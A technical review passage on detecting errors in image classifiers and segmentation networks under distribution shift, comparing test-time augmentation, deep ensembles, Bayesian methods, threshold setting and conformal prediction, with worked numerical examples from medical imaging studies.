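Stable errors are the opposite case, in which the model gives the same wrong answer under every operator. They occur in both language and image models, but Kalita and Singh give an unusually clear example from retinal scans. Their four frozen convolutional networks were right about 63% of the time on OCTMNIST, yet kept 92% of their labels under the operators. One operator, the 2-degree rotation, had no effect on these small scans, but the figure is still about 91% without it. Even if every label change had happened to a wrong prediction, the wrong predictions would have kept 79% of their labels, so most wrong answers must have been stable.

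One possible cause was that the networks had learned their features from ordinary photographs, which look nothing like retinal scans. Kalita and Singh tested this by training the final layer for longer, retraining whole networks on the scans, and training one network from scratch. Full retraining raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, one of the networks, from 63% to 74%, but the network still kept 88% of its labels. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch was right 75% of the time and kept 95% of its labels. Across all 33 runs, the average consistency score was more than 0.10 above accuracy, so unsuitable features cannot be the whole explanation.

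Class frequencies partly explain this. Of the training scans, 47% were normal, 34% showed abnormal blood vessels, 11% showed swelling caused by diabetes and only 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. Each class made up 25% of the test data. The frozen ResNet-18 recognized only 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as any others.

To correct for the difference, Kalita and Singh adjusted each logit:

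$$z'_k=z_k+\ln\pi^{\text{test}}_k-\ln\pi^{\text{train}}_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ in the test or training data. Suppose a network assigns a scan with drusen a probability of 0.80 for "normal" and 0.20 for "drusen", leaving aside the other two classes. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "normal". But normal scans were 5.9 times as common as drusen scans in training and are equally common in the test data, so the correction divides the odds by 5.9. The probability of "drusen" rises to 0.60 and the prediction changes. Altering the scan does not make this correction, because the preference for common classes affects the output on every copy.

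The correction raised recall for drusen from 14% to 53%, averaged over the 33 runs. It also reduced the average gap between consistency and accuracy by about 40%, from 0.264 to 0.162. That calculation used the true class frequencies in the test data, which a hospital may not know. When Kalita and Singh estimated the frequencies from the networks' outputs, without labels, the gap fell only to 0.224. They do not explain the rest of the gap. Frozen networks still had a gap of 0.10 to 0.13 on other scans with the same class frequencies as the training data.

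They then created the same problem deliberately by removing most of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data. The test set still had equal numbers of every class.

| Bird and cat images kept | Recall, birds and cats | Label stability, birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 0.81 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| 2% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.175 | 0.083 |

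With only 2% of the images left, the network missed more than 90% of birds and cats, but label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. This is stronger evidence than the retinal scans because Kalita and Singh changed the training frequencies themselves. Removing images also gave the network less to learn from, but correcting for the frequencies removed 80% of the increase in the gap, so most of the effect seems to come from the network's preference for common classes.

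Changes in the mix of patients cause a related problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm developed for people of all ages that doctors use mostly on elderly people. OOD detection on individual images misses this change because no single image is unfamiliar, but tests that compare groups of images can detect it. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated such changes with retinal images. The best method in that study trained a classifier to distinguish original images from new ones and checked whether the classifier succeeded on batches of up to 500.

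Sensitivity to perturbation can sometimes identify a group of patients in whom a classifier misses more disease. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated chest X-rays by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. They measured how much the rotations changed the features extracted by a network trained on X-rays, then divided the images into four groups by sensitivity. In the most sensitive group, classifiers for four conditions had recall about 0.25 to 0.30 lower than in the more stable groups, even though the classifiers' average confidence was highest in that group.

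Shu and colleagues interpret this as a set of confident errors that ordinary confidence misses. Differences in disease frequency could also explain it. Their average confidences imply that fluid around the lungs was present in about a third of the most stable images but only about 6% of the most sensitive ones. A classifier that associates the sensitive images with healthy patients will give them low probabilities of disease. It will then miss more cases at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, while being confident, and usually right, about the many healthy patients. Shu and colleagues found that the difference in recall remained after they resampled the images to equalize disease frequency, but resampling would not be expected to change recall, because recall depends only on patients who have the disease.

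The classifiers were better at ranking diseased patients above healthy ones in the most sensitive group than in the others, so a lower cut-off for that group might recover many missed cases. The sensitivity score may therefore help identify a group that needs a different cut-off. Shu and colleagues did not directly compare how well the score and confidence detect individual errors.

### Shortcuts and learned invariance

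A model may also make stable errors because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. For example, a classifier may recognize cows partly by the grass around them. If it labels a sheep in a meadow "cow", the label probably won't change under a small rotation, a slight blur or JPEG compression, because the grass is still in the picture. By contrast, corruption disrupts the fine textures that Zhang and colleagues describe.

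*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* gives an example of the kind of confident error that a shortcut could cause. It tested three liver-tumour segmentation networks on scans from other collections. On scans where a network failed completely, two of the networks had average confidences of 0.41 to 0.46, so low confidence would have been a useful warning. The third, a transformer, had an average confidence of about 0.98 because it had outlined the wrong structure. In one collection, a median of 24.5% of its predicted tumour volume lay outside the liver, compared with 0.3% for the other networks.

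A slight blur would leave the wrong structure visible, so the transformer would probably repeat its errors on blurred scans. This is inferred from its confidence, since its outputs on altered scans were not measured, and the results do not identify the feature that misled it. They show that the same shift can make one network confidently wrong and another unsure, so whether a second signal is needed depends on both the network and the shift.

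Training can also make errors stable. Engineers often train networks on flipped, rotated or noisy copies of images with the original labels, so that the outputs become less sensitive to those changes. In the extreme case, a network that always averages its outputs for an image and its mirror image gives exactly the same answer for both, so a horizontal flip never produces disagreement, even when the answer is wrong.

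Real networks are rarely completely invariant, but there is some evidence of this effect. In experiments by Bahat and colleagues, raw disagreement performed worse than softmax confidence on classifiers trained with adversarial examples. A study of MRI scans also found that training for invariance weakened the signal. Using the same alterations in training and monitoring may therefore remove the differences the monitor is supposed to detect.

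Training for robustness can help detect unseen classes if the network becomes stable under perturbation on familiar images but remains sensitive on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues found that perturbing the images improved the average AUROC of one OOD score by 1.5 percentage points on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and by 2.9 points on one trained to withstand corruptions. The benefit depends on the type of training. On ImageNet, two ways of training on altered images improved detection with PRO, while two other robust networks did worse, especially on near OOD images.

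Too little invariance causes the opposite problem: altering an image changes many correct predictions, so a disagreement score would raise many false alarms. The networks in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* were trained only on unaltered images. Replacing each image of colon tissue with a single altered copy reduced one network's accuracy by up to 43 percentage points. Averaging its predictions over 50 copies still gave only 55% accuracy, compared with 87% on the original images. Changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness reduced accuracy less than flips, rotations and crops did, so they may be a better starting point for similar networks.

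Before using an operator, an engineer can check for both problems by applying it to labelled images and counting how often the predicted label changes, separately for correct and wrong predictions. If neither group changes much, the network may be invariant to the operator or the operator may be too weak. If both groups change often, the operator is probably too strong or too unfamiliar to the network.

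## Comparison with ensembles and Bayesian methods

When a network makes the same error on every altered copy of an input, a different network might still answer differently. Deep ensembles and Bayesian methods use such disagreement to estimate uncertainty. They usually require more computation, so they are only worthwhile if they catch errors that a perturbation signal misses.

### What each method varies

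Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. A perturbation signal keeps the weights fixed and compares the outputs $f(T_1(x);\theta),\dots,f(T_K(x);\theta)$ on perturbed versions $T_1(x),\dots,T_K(x)$ of the input. Bayesian methods and deep ensembles instead compare $f(x;\theta_1),\dots,f(x;\theta_M)$, the outputs on the same input under different weights. A Bayesian method samples the weights from an approximation to the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. A deep ensemble gets each set of weights from a separate training run.

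Networks can agree on familiar inputs and disagree under shift because training data rarely determine a network's behavior on all inputs. Suppose a regression model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The correct answer is always $x_1$, but the two features are equal in every training example, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Because the features are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, and the difference between the weights stays constant. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) therefore ends at (1, 0), which is model A in the table, and a run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0, 1), which is model B.

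| Input | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Gap between A and B | Change in B when $x_2$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shifted, (2, −1) | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.1 |

Under the shift, the gap between the two models rises from 0 to 3. Perturbing model B's input gives the same result as it did before the shift, even though B is now badly wrong. Real networks are not linear, so their sensitivity can rise on unfamiliar inputs. Perturbation signals depend on this rise, but nothing in B's training guarantees it.

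Ensembles can miss errors too. If both runs had ended at (0, 1), the models would have agreed on the wrong answer. Networks trained on the same clean photographs may also make the same confident mistake on a noisy one, and blurring that photograph slightly might expose the mistake.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran an influential early comparison of these methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on clean data and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test set (16 types of corruption at five strengths each). Their deep ensembles contained ten networks, and their MC dropout averaged 128 passes through one network. They fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on clean validation images.

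The table summarizes the ECE across the corrupted versions, including the lower and upper quartiles.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
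| MC dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The ensemble's advantage appears mainly where calibration is hardest. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was better calibrated than the ensemble and needed only one network. At the upper quartile, temperature scaling had an ECE of 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble, and on ImageNet the ensemble's ECE was less than half that of temperature scaling.

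Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did better simply because it was larger. Doubling the number of filters in a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption, so size does not seem to explain the ensemble's advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, though larger ensembles still improved slightly.

Better calibration did not always mean better probabilities overall. On ImageNet, MC dropout had a lower median ECE than the single network but a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). The ensemble's median Brier score was 0.667.

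The ranking also changed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Variational inference, a Bayesian method that fits a simple probability distribution to each weight, did best when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted sideways. But it had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits, and Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. They warn that the ranking on MNIST does not carry over to other data sets.

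Varying only the last layer of a network saved computation but brought little benefit. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, last-layer dropout had a median ECE of 13.6%, slightly worse than the single network. Results from Kalita and Singh's small ensembles, whose members differ only in their final layers, are therefore poor evidence of how deep ensembles behave.

The benchmark shows how strong a baseline ensembles are, but it did not include TTA, so a comparison with perturbation signals has to come from other work.

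### Calibrating ensembles for real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues updated the comparison using 420 models and eight classification tasks. They tested shifts such as new scanners, tissue staining methods from other hospitals, and wildlife cameras in new locations, rather than added noise and blur. They combined five training methods with ten ways of correcting the predicted probabilities after training, then built each ensemble from three trained models chosen at random.

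The ensembles were better calibrated than single models under shift, regardless of the correction applied. This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond synthetic corruption. However, the ensemble members could differ in architecture as well as random initialization, so three models with the same architecture might improve calibration less.

Fine-tuning a large pretrained model, such as CLIP, also improved calibration under shift. Ensembles of these fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. An engineer can build such an ensemble by fine-tuning several existing models, without having to pretrain them.

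Applying temperature scaling to the ensemble's averaged prediction gave better calibration on familiar data, but applying it to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift. This is compatible with Rahaman and Thiery's advice to fit the temperature after averaging, because the underconfidence they wanted to avoid on familiar data can help under shift. Such underconfidence may also have helped Hekler and colleagues, who fitted their corrections before averaging over altered copies.

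Roschewitz and colleagues improved a single model's calibration under shift with little extra work. They added photographs of textures to the images they used to fit the temperature, about one texture for every ten ordinary images, and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. Calibration improved even for medical scans that look nothing like the textures.

For ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse, both on familiar data and under shift. One possible reason is that the textures raise the temperature while averaging already lowers confidence, so together they make the ensemble underconfident.

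Training can also produce less extreme probabilities. Label smoothing moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. With four classes and the strength used in the study, the correct class gets a target of 0.9625 instead of 1. Entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Among models trained from scratch with no later correction, using both methods gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and halved the ECE of standard training on two of them. Calibration on familiar data often got worse, as it did for several methods that helped under shift.

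### When accurate Bayesian averaging fails

Approximating the Bayesian average over a network's weights more accurately may not improve performance under shift. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that an average computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo performed worse under covariate shift than one conventionally trained network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a computationally intensive sampling method that follows the posterior much more closely than dropout does.

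Their explanation concerns weights that the training data leave undetermined. Suppose 100 pixels at the edge of an image are black, with value 0, in every training example. The weights on those pixels never affect the output, so the data provide no information about them, and their posterior is the same as their prior, the distribution assumed before training. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and a new camera gives each of the 100 pixels a value of 0.5, the pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5 to the input of a hidden unit. This amount differs between sampled networks. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights pushes these unused weights to zero, so the bright pixels have no effect.

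The same problem arises whenever some combination of features never varies in training, as with $x_1-x_2$ in the earlier example. A method can signal a shift well and still predict poorly under it. On the shifted input, models A and B disagree by 3, which is a useful warning. But the correct answer is 2, which model A predicts alone, and averaging the two models gives 0.5.

One reply is that the prior is at fault. Izmailov and colleagues proposed priors that keep weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary, and these made Bayesian networks more robust to many shifts. Another reply is that most practical methods avoid the problem because they approximate the posterior less closely. Both replies seem right, but they weaken the argument that being closer to exact Bayesian inference makes a method reliable under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues also cite a large comparison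 by Seligmann and colleagues (2023), *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, in which ensembling made calibration more robust under shift than any single Bayesian method.

### Which kind of uncertainty TTA measures

Kahl and colleagues used segmentation to test whether TTA captures aleatoric uncertainty (from ambiguity in the data) or epistemic uncertainty (from lack of knowledge). They measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the predictions on the individual copies, and epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between those predictions, expressed as mutual information.

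Their theoretical argument starts with a network trained on flipped and noisy copies of its training images. If the network fits the training data perfectly, it gives every copy of a training image the same output, so the mutual information is zero. Mutual information above zero on a new image means that the image differs somehow from the training data. Training on that image would remove the disagreement between the outputs for its copies, so the disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty. Average entropy can stay high even when all the copies agree, for example at a blurred boundary.

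Kahl and colleagues tested for aleatoric uncertainty by correlating each uncertainty map with a map of where human or simulated annotators disagreed. They tested for epistemic uncertainty by measuring how well each uncertainty score separated shifted images from in-distribution ones.

They used artificial shapes with blurred edges, lung nodules outlined by four annotators, and driving scenes in which they randomly switched some labels. The artificial shift introduced new shapes and colours. One lung shift went from solid to non-solid nodules (the texture shift), and the other from benign to malignant ones. The driving shift went from a video game to real streets. The table gives the results for TTA. They scored each image by its most uncertain patch.

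| Data | Correlation with ambiguity, average entropy | Correlation with ambiguity, mutual information | AUROC for shift, average entropy | AUROC for shift, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Lung nodules, texture shift | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Lung nodules, malignancy shift | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Driving scenes | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

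On the artificial shapes and driving scenes, disagreement between copies clearly reflected the shift more than the ambiguity. The separation was weaker on the lung nodules, and the two measures detected the malignancy shift equally well.

Kahl and colleagues conclude that TTA is best suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty. Their results support this for mutual information, but average entropy over the same augmented copies matched the ambiguity better on all four data sets. The dispute therefore seems to come partly from treating TTA as a single measure. Detecting a shift also tests only part of epistemic uncertainty, because a network can lack knowledge about images that look familiar.

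### TTA against a deep ensemble

Kahl and colleagues also compared TTA with ensembles of five networks. With mutual information as the uncertainty measure, TTA detected the driving shift slightly better than the ensemble (AUROC 0.93 against 0.91). The ensemble did better on both lung shifts, texture (0.65 against 0.59) and malignancy (0.89 against 0.86). MC dropout scored only 0.46 on the driving shift.

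The ranking changed when the task was to find bad segmentations among the shifted images. Risk here was 1 minus the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. On the real street scenes, summing the average entropy over the whole image gave an AURC of 0.355 for the ensemble and 0.364 for TTA, compared with 0.369 for softmax confidence (lower is better). TTA's mutual information, which was the best score for recognizing street scenes as unfamiliar, did worse than softmax confidence on this task, with an AURC of 0.376.

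Most of the ensemble's advantage over TTA in this test came from better segmentations rather than better ranking. The ensemble's AURC was 0.009 lower than TTA's, and about 0.007 of that difference would have remained if both methods had ranked perfectly. An engineer who keeps the original network's output and uses the ensemble only as a monitor would lose most of that advantage.

On the lung nodules with the texture shift, TTA detected failures better than the ensemble, but the shifted test set had only 20 nodules. Kahl and colleagues found that ensembles were the most robust method across tasks and that TTA was often an adequate lightweight alternative. The evidence supports this as a general tendency, with exceptions in both directions.

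In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested 39 configurations, including a plain network for comparison. The others used TTA, MC dropout, earlier video frames or a combination of these. They used real street scenes from Cityscapes and computer-generated ones from VIPER, and also trained networks on one data set and tested them on the other. Their TTA flipped images horizontally, rescaled them by factors of 0.8 and 1.25, or did both.

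Smith and Ferrie agree that TTA is a simple and effective standard choice. Combining it with MC dropout helped mainly with calibration in semantic segmentation. In most other tests, combined methods performed at roughly the average of the individual methods, so adding a second source of variation often wasted computation.

For panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects such as two adjacent cars, the plain network was often best at failure detection. The cross-dataset shift sharply reduced the absolute performance of every method. Relative to the plain network, results ranged from 100% worse, for an outlier in panoptic calibration, to more than 10% better in OOD detection. A result for TTA on one task is therefore weak evidence of its value on another.

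The study has two limitations as a comparison with ensembles. It calls any set of outputs an "ensemble", including those from TTA, but tests no ensemble of independently trained networks. For failure and OOD detection, it also reports each method with its best uncertainty measure. There were 11 measures to choose from for the methods with several outputs and only six for the plain network, which may exaggerate the advantage of the methods with several outputs.

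Kahl and colleagues added noise to their copies, but Smith and Ferrie left it out because it seriously worsened the segmentations. The likely reason is that their networks had not seen noisy images in training.

### Tumour segmentation across hospitals

*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for deep ensembles. The study tested many methods on five public datasets of 3D medical scans, with realistic shifts between training and test data. The most consistent method averaged the Dice scores between all pairs of outlines produced by an ensemble's members. If three networks produce outlines with pairwise Dice scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the confidence score for the scan is 0.8. Comparing whole outlines also avoids having to combine thousands of pixel-level uncertainties into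 one number.

A perturbation method can use the same comparison with a single network. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, did this for glioma, a type of brain tumour. Their method alters the network's hidden features so that their overall statistics match those of another scan. For each channel of features $F$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

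$$\tilde F=\sigma'\,\frac{F-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu'$$

where $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ come from a training scan. Suppose a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. A feature with value 6 is one standard deviation above the mean, so if the training scan has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the new value is 1.5. The pattern of high and low values survives, but the overall level and contrast change.

The method repeats this with four training scans and produces a new tumour outline each time. Its disagreement score is 1 minus the average Dice score between the new outlines and the original. The method needs no retraining, but it needs access to the hidden features and stored statistics from the training scans.

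Le and colleagues compared five scores on two collections of scans, BraTS and UTSW. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both, counting the worst 20% of segmentations in each setting as failures. Entropy measures the uncertainty of the original output within the predicted tumour. The ensemble had three networks. The last score in the table averages each image's ranks on feature replacement and entropy. All values are AUROCs for failure detection.

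| Score | BraTS to BraTS | BraTS to UTSW | UTSW to BraTS | UTSW to UTSW | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.871 | 0.807 | 0.760 | 0.905 | 0.836 |
| TTA disagreement | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.930 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Feature replacement | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.873 |
| Feature replacement and entropy | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.920 | 0.891 |

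Entropy was better than every disagreement score on familiar UTSW scans but worse than all of them under both shifts. This fits the idea that disagreement becomes more useful when the data shift. Combining entropy with feature replacement did well in all four settings. Reviewing the most suspicious 20% of scans with this combined score would have found 67% of the failures on average, compared with 65% for TTA, 65% for the ensemble, and 56% for entropy alone.

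The results suggest that TTA does worse than the ensemble under shift, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much worse. In the table, TTA trails by 0.006 in one direction and 0.018 in the other, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily. In a separate experiment on resource use, with a network trained on BraTS, TTA matched the ensemble on familiar scans (0.922 vs. 0.921) but trailed it on shifted ones (0.780 vs. 0.838). That experiment used a single random seed, while the BraTS-to-UTSW results in the table average three.

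The choice of metric matters here too. Zenk and colleagues favour risk-coverage analysis, partly because AUROC requires a cut-off between failed and successful segmentations. When Le and colleagues used AURC, the ensemble and the combined score tied at 0.114, ahead of TTA at 0.118 and feature replacement alone at 0.121. They chose the combined score on the same benchmark, so its lead may shrink on new data.

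Replacing a scan's feature statistics doesn't isolate the effect of the scanner. A simple classifier could use these statistics to identify which hospital a BraTS scan came from with a balanced accuracy of 49%, compared with 17% by chance. But the statistics also contained information about how aggressive the tumour was, so replacing them may change more than the scan's appearance.

Le and colleagues also trained networks to give the same output when the feature statistics changed. This training did not consistently improve segmentation, and it made feature replacement worse at detecting failures. They did not measure its effect on TTA.

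### An ensemble from one trained network

Part of the compute an ensemble needs goes to training each network separately. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) avoids this repeated training by making several networks from one. The method randomly changes some weights in a hidden layer, then uses least squares, without labels, to refit the next layer so that its outputs on a set of familiar inputs stay close to the original ones. Repeating the procedure gives a set of networks that nearly agree on familiar data but may disagree elsewhere.

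In the two-feature example, suppose a trained network computes a hidden value $h=0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ and outputs $h$. A random change turns the weights into 0.9 and 0.3. On familiar inputs, where the features are equal, the hidden value becomes 1.2 times as large, so the refitted output layer divides it by 1.2. The effective weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. The new network still outputs 2 for the familiar input (2, 2), but for the shifted input (2, −1) it outputs 1.25, while the original outputs 0.5.

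Not every random change makes the networks disagree. If both weights had become 0.6, refitting would have restored the original network's output on every input. More generally, Quint shows that the difference remaining on a new input is the part of the change that cannot be predicted from the familiar inputs. If the change is still predictable from them after the shift, the networks continue to agree, even if their shared answer is wrong.

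Quint tested the method on simulated robot dynamics, a regression task, and on image classifiers, including a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights. The networks often disagreed more under shift, while their predictions on familiar data stayed close to the original network's. Building and storing them took much less computation and storage than a deep ensemble requires. But the method cannot reproduce all the variety of independent training, because every member starts from the same solution. If the original network relies on a shortcut in an earlier layer, all the other members rely on it too.

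### Comparisons at equal compute

Comparing the methods fairly requires separate figures for training, storage and use, because each method is efficient in a different respect. In the table, $K$ is the number of altered copies or random samples, and $M$ is the number of networks.

| Method | Training runs | Storage | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling | 1 | 1 network | 1 |
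| TTA | 1 | 1 network | $K$ |
| MC dropout | 1, with dropout | 1 network | $K$ |
| Variational inference | 1, with a special method | about 2 networks | $K$ |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ networks | $M$ |
| Perturb and Correct | 1, plus refitting | 1 network and the altered layers | $M$, partly shared |

TTA clearly needs less training and storage than an ensemble, but often no less computation when making predictions. Kahl and colleagues used four passes for TTA on the driving scenes and five for the ensemble, so their nearly tied results there took almost the same amount of computation. On the lung nodules, the ensemble detected both shifts better even though TTA used 16 passes. In the glioma study's timing experiment, TTA took 1.25 seconds per scan and the three-network ensemble took 1.06 seconds. At roughly equal running time, the ensemble therefore did as well as TTA on familiar scans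 and better on shifted ones.

Faster perturbations can change this ranking. Feature replacement with one training scan, combined with entropy, took 0.72 seconds in the same experiment. It runs the first part of the network once and repeats only the part that draws the outline. Its AUROC was 0.955 on familiar scans and 0.885 on shifted ones, higher than the ensemble's on both. These figures also come from one seed, so the saving in time is better established than the gain in accuracy.

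A single network also performed about as well as an ensemble in some of the tests by Ashukha and colleagues and by Mi and colleagues, but neither result shows that the same would hold under distribution shift.

If training is impossible, as with a downloaded model whose training data are private, a deep ensemble is not an option and the main alternative to TTA is softmax confidence. If several networks are already available, an engineer can give each a different altered copy of the input, which adds variation without adding forward passes. The disagreement then reflects differences in both the networks and the alterations, so a high score does not show which caused it.

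## Setting alarm thresholds when the data change

An engineer needs a threshold to act on an uncertainty score. Outputs on one side of it go through, and outputs on the other raise an alarm, which might send the case to a person. Engineers usually compute the score on labelled validation data and pick a threshold that catches enough errors without too many false alarms.

AUROC doesn't show whether an alarm threshold will work on new data, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose correct outputs have disagreement scores between 0.01 and 0.05, wrong ones score between 0.08 and 0.15, and the threshold is 0.06. If a new camera adds 0.10 to every score, every wrong output still scores higher than every correct one, so the AUROC remains 1, but every output now raises an alarm. If the camera instead halves every score, the AUROC is also 1, but the wrong outputs score only 0.04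 to 0.075 and many no longer reach the threshold.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* trained a network on one collection of retinal photographs and tested it on two others. The Dice score fell by 6.5 points, but the uncertainty scores still detected wrong pixels with an AUROC above 0.83. The paper concludes that passing uncertain pixels to a person remains reliable under shift. The AUROC supports only the weaker claim that the uncertainty scores still tended to rank wrong pixels above correct ones.

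Its results on familiar photographs depended heavily on how the threshold was set. With a single threshold for all images, TTA sent 13.2% of pixels to a person and cut the error rate among the rest by 55%. With a separate threshold for each image, set to send the most uncertain quarter of its pixels, TTA cut the error rate among the rest by 80%, though part of that gain must come from reviewing almost twice as many pixels. Separate thresholds also keep the workload constant if a new camera raises every score, but a person has to review a quarter of the pixels even in an image without errors.

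### Error rates and missed errors

A shift can change both how often the model is wrong and how well the alarm works. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong. The alarm catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct outputs. After a shift, 20% of the outputs are wrong, and the alarm catches 50% of the errors and flags 20% of the correct outputs.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
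|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 160 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 980 | 1,600 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 38% |
| Error rate among unflagged outputs | 0.5% | 13.5% |

After the shift, the alarm catches a smaller share of errors and flags a larger share of correct outputs, yet more of its alarms, as a proportion, point to real errors. Before the shift, an error was 8 times as likely as a correct output to raise an alarm (80% against 10%), and afterwards it was only 2.5 times as likely. But the odds that an output is wrong rose about 12-fold, from 1:49 to 1:4, which more than offsets that drop.

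Misses grew 25-fold. The higher error rate alone would have raised them tenfold, to 400, and the lower detection rate multiplied them by another 2.5. A team that reviews only flagged cases would not see the added misses. Its reviewers would find real errors more often, so the team might conclude that the alarm had improved.

Someone has to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs to discover missed errors. A sample of 100 would contain, on average, fewer than one error before the shift and 13 or 14 after it. Resetting the threshold takes more labels, because only errors can be used to measure the detection rate. An estimated detection rate of 80% based on 20 errors has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Finding 20 errors takes about 1,000 labelled outputs at the old error rate and about 100 at the new one.

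If reviewers can still handle only the original 1,140 cases, even a perfect ranking would leave 860 of the 2,000 errors unreviewed.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and a separate set of labelled calibration images. Suppose we have 99 calibration images and want a set of classes that contains the true class 95% of the time.

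1. For each calibration image, compute a score that is high when the classifier does badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the true class.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. In general, for $n$ images and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, this is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
3. For a new image, output every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

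If the threshold is 0.90, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.10. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.70 for "bear", 0.25 for "ape" and 0.05 for "meerkat", the set contains "bear" and "ape".

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, in which case the set contains the true class. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier will produce large sets.

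In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the true class, which is unrelated to coverage in a risk-coverage curve. The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all inputs. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, and five in six cases are easy. Average coverage is then 95%. If the hospital starts to receive equal numbers of easy and hard cases, coverage falls to 89%, even though no individual image looks unfamiliar.

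#### Adding test-time augmentation

*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* averages the logits from up to 12 altered versions of an image to make conformal sets smaller. It learns the weights for this average on 20% of the labelled data and calibrates on the other 80%. If the same images were used for both, the weights would fit those images better than new ones, and their scores would no longer be exchangeable with the scores of new images.

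On ImageNet, the average prediction set shrank from 37.8 classes to 31.2 at 99% coverage, and from 2.5 to 2.3 at 90% coverage. TTA had corrected the top prediction for only 3% of the images whose sets shrank. More often, the true class moved up from a low rank, for example from 200th to 100th. The learned weights for blur were consistently zero, although blur was the most useful operator for detecting errors on noisy images. An engineer who learns the weights on clean data could therefore discard an operator that would be needed after a later shift.

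On images with four types of corruption, TTA made the prediction sets 14% smaller on average without lowering coverage. But the thresholds were set on clean images, and coverage on the corrupted images fell short of the target both with and without TTA.

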